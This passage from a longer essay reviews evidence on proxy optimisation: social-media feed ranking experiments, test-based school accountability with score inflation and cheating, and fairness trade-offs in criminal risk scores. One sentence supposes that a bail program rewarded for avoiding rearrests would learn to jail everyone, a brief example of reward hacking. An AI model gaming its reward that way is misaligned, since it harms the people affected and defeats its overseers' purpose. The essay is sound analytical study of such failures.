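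These null results are weaker evidence for engagement ranking than they look. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to a chronological or a ranked feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their political views, which matches the Meta result. But those who switched the other way moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, and began following different accounts. An experiment that turns a ranker off may therefore miss effects the ranker has already had. Neither switch affected polarisation or wellbeing.

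A chronological feed is also a blunt treatment, since it changes everything at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to polarise people. They used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, in the feeds of 1,256 X users. These posts made up about a tenth of what the participants saw. After three days without changes, they moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

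A week later, users who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and users who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, but they are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, but their sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

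### Several verdicts on the same rankers

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans like one post, while 45 per cent of each group like another. If the groups are equal in size, the first post has more support on average (50 per cent against 45). A simple bridging ranker might multiply the two shares, as the Nash product multiplies each party's benefits, and would rank the second post higher (0.20 against 0.09).

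In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging and related ideas on 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. About 2,700 people kept the platforms' own ranking. For the rest, a browser extension applied one of five new rankers to their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. Two rankers used a Google classifier to promote posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. Google's Jigsaw unit, which makes the classifier, helped fund both rankers. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth substituted posts that challenged party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political leanings.

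Averaged over all five, the rankers had these effects:

| Standard | Result | Ranking it favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Civic effect:** affective polarisation | Down 0.027 standard deviations | New |
| **Enjoyment:** reported experiences on social media | Worse by 0.038 standard deviations | Platforms' own |
| **Wellbeing** | No significant effect | Neither |
| **Knowledge of the news** | No significant effect | Neither |
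| **Revenue:** active time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day | Platforms' own |
| **Revenue:** active time on Reddit | Down 0.20 minutes a day | Platforms' own |
| **Revenue:** active time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day | New |

The ranker that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but made reported experiences worse by 0.068, so the split is not a result of averaging different rankers together. People could also disagree about whether some of the individual results are improvements. Participants became warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, which a party organiser might regret. Anyone who thinks people already spend too long on social media would reverse the verdicts on time spent there.

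All these effects are small. The extra time on X comes to about ten minutes a month. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which Stray and colleagues equate with about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The polarisation result is also less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. It passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, but the experiment had ten main outcomes. If the rankers did nothing, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still pass about 40 per cent of the time. The sample also shrank over time, with only 3,739 responses to the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from the rest. However, the estimated effects of all five rankers were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of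 similar size.

The ranker closest to the definition of bridging chose posts for their appeal to both parties. Its effect on polarisation was not significant, and it was the only ranker that reduced time on X. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, which promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, did better. It lowered polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations and raised general trust in other people, without significantly worsening users' reported experience.

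An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, also found that a less toxic feed need not be less pleasant. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how researchers assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. A third feed limited the influence of constant posters and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. But Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on a network where both parties are well represented.

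The researchers also tested how accurately users judged other people's views of toxic posts. The engagement feed made their estimates worse and the third feed improved them. Bridging does not always improve accuracy, however. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a set of four experiments on a simulated network, a bridging ranker reduced moral and emotional political posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of this content was. A feed that makes the public look calmer than it is may improve civility while giving users a less accurate view of other people.

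None of these experiments could reproduce what the Polish party described, because they changed what a few thousand people saw while politicians and publishers went on writing for everyone else. If a whole platform changed its ranking, the posts themselves would probably change, and Stray and colleagues expect that this would make the benefits of their rankers larger. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise argues that a ranker that damages democracy damages it for the control group too, so comparing users cannot detect the harm.

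### Was engagement ranking worse?

Facebook's five points for an angry face come closest to being worse by every party's standard, although publishers who relied on outrage presumably lost some readers when Facebook removed the points. X's ranking in 2024 may be another case, since *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation and seems to have increased time on X. If that holds on phones, which the extension could not reach, X could have had a feed that was better for both the public and the company. But on Facebook the same ranker seems to have reduced the time people spent, so the company could reasonably prefer its own ranking.

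Whether engagement ranking was worse on average depends on how the outcomes are weighted. Considering only polarisation and user experience from the table, the platforms' own ranking does better if a standard deviation of each gets equal weight. The new rankers do better if a standard deviation of polarisation gets more than about 1.4 times the weight of a standard deviation of experience. The data cannot determine the right weights, because standard deviations measure how much people's answers vary, not how much the answers matter.

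The result of the third test, harm to an identifiable group, depends on the judge's politics. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranker promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news media. A liberal can count the resulting shift in opinion as a harm to people who share liberal aims, while a conservative can call it a correction.

These verdicts would differ even if every outcome were easy to measure, but that disagreement does not explain why companies chose engagement. Companies can measure clicks within seconds, while wellbeing and civic effects take months to appear. They would have had much the same reason to start with clicks even if all their users had wanted the same thing from their feeds.

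## What did test-based accountability in schools show?

In the early 1990s, some American states began to judge public schools by their pupils' test scores and to punish schools that did badly. This is a slow form of outcome-based training, and it has gone on long enough for researchers to follow some of the pupils into adulthood and see whether they benefited.

### What No Child Left Behind rewarded

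Congress made the practice national with the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. Dee and Jacob (2010) describe its rules in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*. Schools had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14), and at least once more in high school. Each state chose a pass mark, called proficiency, and rated schools on whether enough of their pupils reached it, overall and within key groups. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their targets had to offer transfers to other schools, then replace staff, and finally restructure. The aim was for all children to reach proficiency by 2014 (Regenstein, Boer and Zavitkovsky, 2018, *Establishing Achievable Goals*).

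Almost everyone wants children to learn reading and arithmetic, but people disagree about how much those skills matter compared with science, history, music, curiosity or good citizenship, and about which children a school should help first. The act's rewards implied an answer to both questions. A school earned nothing for its orchestra, for raising a pupil from far below the pass mark to just below it, or for helping a good pupil become an excellent one.

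Supporters had a serious case for these choices. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020) says such systems are meant to help all pupils meet high academic standards, whatever their background. The targets for separate groups stopped a school from hiding its poorest pupils' failures behind a good average. A parent who cares most about the school orchestra can share that purpose and still think the state has measured too little of what a school does.

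### Scores that rose faster than learning

The psychologist Donald Campbell had given the best-known warning about such schemes in the 1970s, in a paper on how to evaluate government programmes. The more governments use a number to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He offered this rule, now known as Campbell's law, as a pessimistic generalisation about the United States and admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

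One of Campbell's anecdotes came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught struggling pupils and their pay depended on the pupils' gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by pointing out that the agreed goal was a higher score. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once teachers aimed at the scores. His law applies even when nobody disputes the goal. In another of his examples, Soviet nail factories with a target for total weight made only their largest nails, which didn't help anyone who needed small ones.

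Texas seemed at first to be an exception. Its scores rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle", and the state's system became a template for the federal act. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a test that carries no rewards or penalties for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group. On the national test they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

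The gap between Black and white pupils grew slightly on the national test but shrank on the state test, where it ended up about half as large as on the national test. Texas clearly outpaced the country on the national test only in fourth-grade mathematics, and even there the gains on the state test were much larger.

Researchers call this score inflation. Klein and colleagues did not know what caused it in Texas, but they thought narrow practice was a plausible explanation. The state published its questions after each test, the next year's questions were similar, and teachers reported spending a lot of class time preparing pupils for the test. In a small side study of 20 Texan schools, pupils who did well on the state mathematics test also tended to do well on a different mathematics test a few weeks later, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between the schools' average scores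 on the two tests was only 0.02. If that held across the state, the ratings would have been almost useless for identifying which schools taught mathematics well, which was their purpose. But the 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample.

Another team at the RAND Corporation, where Klein worked, had praised Texas that same year for its results on the national test. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that Klein's less flattering paper appeared two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The two findings are compatible, because Texan pupils could do better than similar pupils elsewhere while the state test exaggerated how quickly they were improving.

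Similar patterns appeared outside Texas. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found that gains in mathematics on Kentucky's state test in the 1990s were about four times as large as on the national test. Earlier work by Jacob, summarised by Dee and Jacob, found that scores on Chicago's high-stakes test rose in both subjects, but younger pupils made no similar gains on a low-stakes state exam.

Some of the gains in Chicago were fraudulent. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary classrooms each year. They looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and the gain faded the next, and where the answers formed an improbable pattern, such as many pupils giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions. These two signs are largely unrelated in honest classrooms.

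In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions. In the classrooms they most suspected, reading scores had risen by 28.8 points in a year, twice the city's average of 14.3. On the retest a few weeks later, those classrooms' scores fell by 16.2 points. Classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answer patterns kept their gains.

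Small threats were enough to encourage cheating. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and began holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classrooms but not in others, even though the city had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation. Jacob and Levitt also cite evidence that schools served more calories on test days and suspended disruptive pupils during testing.

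A school can also raise its pass rate honestly by choosing which pupils to teach hardest. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested for this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010) by comparing Chicago pupils under the new rules with earlier pupils who had started at the same level. Reading and mathematics scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, for whom extra help could make the difference between failing and passing, but the weakest pupils gained nothing. The rules harmed this group by using a pass mark instead of, say, each pupil's progress. Such harm does not seem inevitable, though, since Dee and Jacob found that nationally the act's gains in mathematics were about as large at the bottom of the range as at the top.

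### What became of the pupils

Most states already had some form of school accountability by 2000, so Dee and Jacob could compare them with states where the No Child Left Behind Act introduced it. They found that by 2007 the act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with especially large gains for Hispanic pupils. These gains are not score inflation, because Dee and Jacob used the national test. Teachers also reported that pupils attended better and showed more intellectual interest.

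But the act also led districts to spend nearly $600 more per pupil, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Reading scores did not detectably improve, even though teachers had moved time to reading from science and social studies. On this evidence, the change was close to a loss by everyone's standard, because students spent less time on science and social studies without a measurable gain in reading.

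Most people care about test scores because of what they may lead to. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) linked the school records of more than a million American children to their later tax records. They found that one year with a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores increased a pupil's earnings at 28 by about 1.3 per cent. This is strong evidence that scores can measure something of lasting value. However, the data came from a district and a period in which teachers had little to gain from high scores, and Campbell would have expected scores to be informative under those conditions.

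Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), studied what happens when schools do have something to gain. They followed nearly 900,000 pupils who entered Texas high schools in the second half of the 1990s. A school's rating depended on the pass rate of its weakest group of pupils in its weakest subject. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995 and 50 per cent by 2000. Because the threshold rose, a school could be safe one year and at risk of that rating the next, so Deming and colleagues compared pupils who had attended the same school at different times. They made a similar comparison for schools within reach of a high rating, "Recognized".

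Pupils who had already failed a test in eighth grade felt most of the effects:

| Effect on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade test | School trying to avoid "Low-Performing" | School trying to reach "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time** | +4.7 points | No significant effect |
| **Attended a four-year college** | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| **Earned a bachelor's degree** | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
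| **Annual earnings at 25** | +$298 | −$748 |

The changes in the first three rows are in percentage points. Because few of these pupils went to college at all, the small gain in bachelor's degrees is about 30 per cent of their usual rate. The average gain in earnings across all pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating was around 1 per cent, which is similar to the effect of one of Chetty's better teachers but not statistically significant in the main analysis.

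The same test helped weak pupils in schools at risk of the lowest rating but harmed them in schools close to a high rating, and the number of failing pupils may explain the difference. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, only 56 per cent of pupils had passed eighth-grade mathematics, so a school could escape that rating only by teaching large numbers of failing pupils better. In schools close to a high rating, 84 per cent had passed, and the average year group had 114 pupils, which leaves about 18 who had failed. A school could deal with so few by classing them as special education pupils, whose scores did not count and who no longer had to pass the exam to graduate. Deming and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation strong but suggestive, and Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* gives the same account of what the higher-performing schools did.

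In the second result, the weakest pupils lost income, the other pupils gained nothing detectable, and the school got a better rating, which hardly anyone would defend. Both columns of the table cover the same subjects, exam and decade, so people disagreed about the aims of schooling equally in both. The results differed because some schools could get round the rule more easily than others.

Klein and colleagues found heavily inflated scores in the same state and decade, though among younger pupils. Scores can be inflated even when pupils benefit, because a teacher under pressure may spend some weeks drilling the question types most common on the test and teach more mathematics for the rest of the year. Even if the high schools' scores also overstated what pupils had learned, some of those pupils left school better off than they otherwise would have.

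Later studies of long-run effects are mostly favourable. Mansfield and Slichter (2026), in *The Long-Run Effects of Consequential School Accountability*, estimate that a typical system, with high-stakes tests in seven grades, kept pupils in education for an extra 0.1 years. Incomes rose too, but in most versions of the analysis the rise could be due to chance. They found no sign in pupils' later jobs that teaching to the test had narrowed their skills. Eren, Figlio and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Long-Run Criminal Activity, and Self-Sufficiency*, found that when a school in one southern state received a rating near the bottom of the scale, its pupils committed less crime as adults and relied less on welfare.

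People with very different ideas about education can welcome higher earnings and less crime, so these studies rely less on a disputed view of education than test scores do. They still leave much out, and Kirabo Jackson's *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) examined some of what is missing, using data on ninth graders in North Carolina. Jackson measured each teacher's effect on test scores and, separately, on behaviour, which included absences, suspensions, course grades and whether pupils had to repeat the year. The two effects were only weakly related, so the teachers who raised scores were often not the ones who improved behaviour. The effect on behaviour better predicted whether pupils finished high school. Adding it to the test-based measure more than doubled how much of teachers' long-run influence Jackson could predict.

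### A bonus for one task out of two

Jackson's result suggests a school that rewards teachers only for test scores may lose something even if nobody cheats. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which uses the debate over linking teachers' pay to test scores as an example. In their model, a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

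Suppose a teacher divides effort between a tested task, such as arithmetic, and an untested one, such as curiosity. Call the two efforts t and u. The teacher cares about both, and gets a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of effort on either. The school adds a bonus of b for each unit of t. Effort is tiring, and more so when the teacher is already working hard on the other task:

cost = ½(t² + u²) + ½tu

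The teacher chooses t and u to maximise (1 + b)t + u − cost. At the best choice, one more unit of effort on either task brings in exactly as much as it costs:

1 + b = t + ½u

1 = u + ½t

Solving these gives t = ⅔ + (4/3)b and u = ⅔ − ⅔b, for any bonus up to 1. Without a bonus, the teacher puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 0.4, effort on arithmetic rises to 1.2 and effort on curiosity falls to 0.4. The teacher still values curiosity as much as before, but has less energy left for it.

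Someone who values the two tasks equally sees an improvement, because total effort has risen from 1.33 to 1.6, but someone who thinks curiosity matters three times as much as arithmetic sees a loss, because the weighted total has fallen from 2.67 to 2.4. The change is a loss for anyone who gives curiosity more than twice the weight of arithmetic. The size of the bonus doesn't affect this threshold, because each unit of effort gained on arithmetic reduces effort on curiosity by half a unit.

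The dividing line depends on how strongly the tasks compete. If the last term in the cost were 0.8tu instead of 0.5tu, even a small bonus would look like a loss to anyone who gave curiosity more than 1.25 times the weight of arithmetic. If teaching one subject made the other easier to teach, that term would be negative and the bonus would raise both efforts. Evidence can help to show how strongly the tasks compete, though no experiment can determine how much weight curiosity deserves. The time that teachers took from science suggests competition, while the reports of greater intellectual interest suggest that some untested goals do not suffer.

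The burden of effort on the teacher also rises, from 0.67 to 1.04. If that burden is subtracted from the result, the net value falls from 0.67 to 0.56, even for a person who weights the tasks equally. People who disagree about whether to subtract it are disagreeing about whose interests matter.

The distortion can occur without any disagreement among parents, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem when the reward leaves out some attributes. If every parent in a town gave curiosity triple weight, the town would suffer the same loss, and everyone there would call it a failure. The same change in teaching would be a success to some parents and a failure to others if their weights ranged from one to three.

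The model's practical lesson is to weaken or drop the bonus when an important task is hard to measure. An article on VoxEU calls it ironic that states adopted test-based accountability in the name of business practice while economists were trying to explain why firms so rarely tie pay to objective measures. In the model, however, a fixed salary is better only for people who give the untested task enough weight, and the others would give up a gain under it.

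An employer can easily miss the loss, because a measure may remain accurate after it has started to do harm. An article in Education Next gives a hypothetical example in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation that builds few lasting skills. Every pupil loses three weeks, but the best schools still get the best scores, so scores remain highly correlated with true achievement.

### Was the measure locked in?

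No state came close to bringing every child to proficiency by 2014. The federal government began excusing states from the act's targets well before the deadline, and more than 40 received waivers. In December 2015, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to replace the act with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law dropped the federal targets and the fixed sequence of sanctions, and let states decide what to do about most weak schools. It also required states to add at least one other measure of quality, and many chose chronic absence. But it kept the annual reading and mathematics tests, and required states to give the academic measures much more weight than the added ones.

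The penalties lasted about fourteen years, but the measure is still in use. In 2020 the pandemic put state testing on what Bellwether called a "pause". This gave every state a chance to do without the tests, but they returned the following year. This persistence counts as lock-in only if there was a good reason to revise the measure. Civil rights groups had argued strongly for keeping annual tests, because without them nobody could see how far poor and minority pupils were falling behind. People who share that concern would say the tests were kept on their merits.

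States are still changing their tests and what depends on the scores. Massachusetts voters decided in November 2024 that pupils would no longer need to pass the state's tenth-grade tests to graduate, and New York has planned to drop a similar requirement. Texas, where much of test-based accountability began, passed a law in 2025 to replace its end-of-year test with three shorter ones from the 2027–28 school year. Reading and mathematics remain the subjects that count most under these reforms.

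Law school rankings show that a measure can become just as hard to escape when no law requires it. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* gives every American law school a single score. For many years, 40 per cent of the score came from reputation surveys, and most of the rest came from students' entry grades and test scores, graduates' employment, and spending. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school deans and staff for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). Many interviewees thought the ranking was a poor guide to quality, but they could not ignore it because applicants, employers and donors used it.

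Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking did not count at the time, and some hired their own graduates for short periods to improve their employment figures. Earlier rankings also influenced later ones, because the professors and lawyers who filled in the reputation survey knew little about most of the schools on it and tended to rely on impressions they had formed from past rankings. A school with a different purpose, such as training local lawyers from poor families, fell behind because the ranking was designed for schools with other aims.

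In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always ranked first, announced that it would stop supplying data to the magazine. Its dean objected that the formula penalised schools for supporting graduates in public-interest work and for giving aid to students in need. Harvard withdrew on the same day, and more than 40 schools eventually joined them. The magazine ranked them anyway, using figures that law schools must publish. It also changed the formula, cutting the reputation surveys to 25 per cent of the score, giving more weight to employment and bar exam results, and giving full credit for school-funded public-interest jobs. The deans got part of what they wanted, but the magazine still ranked every school on a single scale, with Yale and Stanford tied for first.

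## What did criminal risk scores show?

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date. Judges consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial and, in some states, how to sentence people. Judges can ignore them, so the scores have less power than school ratings. But critics and defenders of the scores disagree in unusually exact terms, and researchers have tested one widely used score in randomised trials.

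### From court records to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, is based on a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violence. To build a score of this kind, researchers take the records of past defendants, find which facts went with later arrests, and give those facts more points. The outcome they try to predict is called the label. They cannot observe it for people who stayed in jail, because nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

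A score does not say what a judge should do. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain that the PSA's scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, such as release without bail. Those rules need cut-offs, and a cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a county thinks that releasing someone who then reoffends is c times as bad as holding someone who would not have. If holding people always prevents the offence, the county should hold a defendant whose probability of reoffending is above

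1 / (1 + c)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15. A value of 2.6 puts the cut-off at 28 per cent, and a value of 15 puts it at 6 per cent. Two counties could therefore accept the same predictions and still disagree about a large share of defendants.

Risk scores are limited in what they can show about reward hacking, because fitting a score to past outcomes is different from training a system by reward. If a county let a program set bail and rewarded it whenever a defendant reached trial without a new arrest, the program would probably learn to jail everyone, since people in jail cannot be rearrested on the street. A risk score makes no decisions, so it cannot take this shortcut, and fitting it more closely to the records only makes it better at predicting them. Both methods still raise the questions of which proxy to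 use and how to act on it. A feedback loop can also form if police use predictions to decide where to patrol, because patrols lead to more arrests, which later predictions are then based on.

### Two kinds of equality

In the dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's score, the best-known critic was the news organisation ProPublica. It obtained the scores of everyone whom Broward County in Florida had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS runs from 1 to 10, with 1–4 labelled low, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts both medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, with these results:

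| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Base rate:** share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| **False positive rate:** share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| **Miss rate:** share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| **Predictive value:** share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and miss rates, while Northpointe based its defence on the predictive values. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but when ProPublica counted only high scores, Black non-reoffenders were still three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Chouldechova also found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake in how ProPublica had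 put together its two-year data, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

The conflict between the two standards doesn't depend on those percentages. Chouldechova derived it from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction. If p is a group's base rate, v the predictive value and m the miss rate, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that in both groups 60 per cent of flagged people reoffend (v) and the score misses 35 per cent of reoffenders (m). The first group has 600 people and a base rate (p) of 50 per cent, and the second has 1,000 people and a base rate of 30 per cent.

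| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| **Reoffend and flagged** | 195 | 195 |
| **Reoffend but missed** | 105 | 105 |
| **Do not reoffend but flagged** | 130 | 130 |
| **Do not reoffend and not flagged** | 170 | 570 |
| **False positive rate** | 130/300 = 43% | 130/700 = 19% |

The score flags the same number of people in each group and wrongly flags 130 in each. Because the first group has only 300 non-reoffenders and the second has 700, the false positive rate is higher in the first. The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and miss rate for Black and white defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have raised the false positive rate from 23 per cent for white defendants to 38 per cent for Black defendants.

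The difference matters to people who would not have reoffended. If a court gave every flagged person in the example 12 months in prison and everyone else none, non-reoffenders would serve an average of 5.2 months in the first group and 2.2 in the second. The court could lower the first group's false positive rate to 19 per cent by flagging fewer of its members, but to keep the predictive value at 60 per cent it would have to miss 72 per cent of that group's reoffenders. If it had a more accurate score for the first group, it could have the same false positive rate (19 per cent) and miss rate (35 per cent) in both groups. A flag would then mean a 78 per cent chance of reoffending in the first group and a 60 per cent chance in the second.

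### Why more data cannot choose between them

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, using three conditions. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that 30 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

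A short calculation shows why the conditions conflict. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

(1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If x is above zero, the equation then has only one solution for p, so the two groups must have the same base rate. If x is zero, y must be 1, so the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Outside these two cases, no score can meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

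The theorem holds even if the people who build the score know the exact probability of reoffending for every kind of record. Collecting more records of the same kind could at best give them that knowledge, so it would not remove the conflict. New kinds of information might make predictions more accurate and the conflict smaller. For example, with a predictive value of 90 per cent and a miss rate of 10 per cent, the false positive rates in the two groups above would be 10 and 4 per cent. Real scores are much less accurate. Given one defendant who reoffends and one who does not, COMPAS ranks them correctly about 64 per cent of the time by ProPublica's estimate and 68 per cent by Northpointe's.

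Someone therefore has to decide which equality matters more. Supporters of equal error rates can argue that people who will not reoffend deserve the same protection from a false alarm, whatever their race. Supporters of calibration can reply, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that without it a judge has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. This is the clearest example so far of a success criterion that stays contested after people agree on the facts, but it does not show that the dispute made COMPAS worse.

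### An arrest is not an offence

The label is flawed in a different way, because risk scores are meant to predict offences but courts can only look up arrests. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people recorded as non-reoffenders may have reoffended without getting caught.

Missing offences would be less of a problem if all offenders were equally likely to be arrested. But members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for offences that police go out looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Researchers who check risk scores for bias have therefore often counted only arrests for violence, assuming that police have less discretion over these arrests. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on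 about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 states.

Fogliato and colleagues found that arrest was more likely when the offender was white. Police made an arrest in 36 per cent of robberies with white offenders and 19 per cent of those with Black offenders. For aggravated assault, the figures were 62 and 44 per cent. The gaps for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference came from where the offences took place. In Memphis, where 89 per cent of the offenders were Black, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville, where 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help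 them. The data include only incidents that police knew about, so they probably overstate how often offenders are caught.

Suppose 40 per cent of the people released in each city commit one assault. At those arrest rates, 22 per cent of the people released in Nashville would have a new arrest on record, but only 10 per cent in Memphis. A score fitted to these records would underestimate the danger in Memphis by more than half relative to Nashville. The two kinds of equality would also appear to conflict, because the recorded base rates differ even though people in both cities commit assault at the same rate.

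This fault is a failure of measurement, like using health costs as a proxy for medical need, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about fairness and the purpose of bail. It can also mislead people about the dispute over fairness, because the base rates that make the two standards conflict are also rates of arrest.

### What judges did with the scores

A risk score helps or harms defendants only if it changes decisions. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. Judges already saw whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high when a new law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail if the risk was low or moderate. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which had no such recommendation, before and after the change.

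The recommendation led judges to waive money bail in an extra 10 to 15 per cent of low- and moderate-risk cases, an increase of about half, even though it gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. But Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reported a similar earlier finding, that judges overrode the recommendation and set cash bail for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendants were Black.

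Waiving bail more often did not greatly increase the number of people released. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same reform found only a small rise, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes another of Stevenson's findings. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be held before trial than urban and suburban ones. Afterward, although the score was the same everywhere, this gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more to the law.

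The same article describes a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of sentencing in Virginia, where judges at first followed a risk score and later relied on it less. Strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment, but it would also have slightly increased reoffending and led to relatively longer sentences for young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of a new arrest, but many judges treat it as a reason for mercy. Some apparent misuse of a score may therefore be a disagreement about what sentencing is for.

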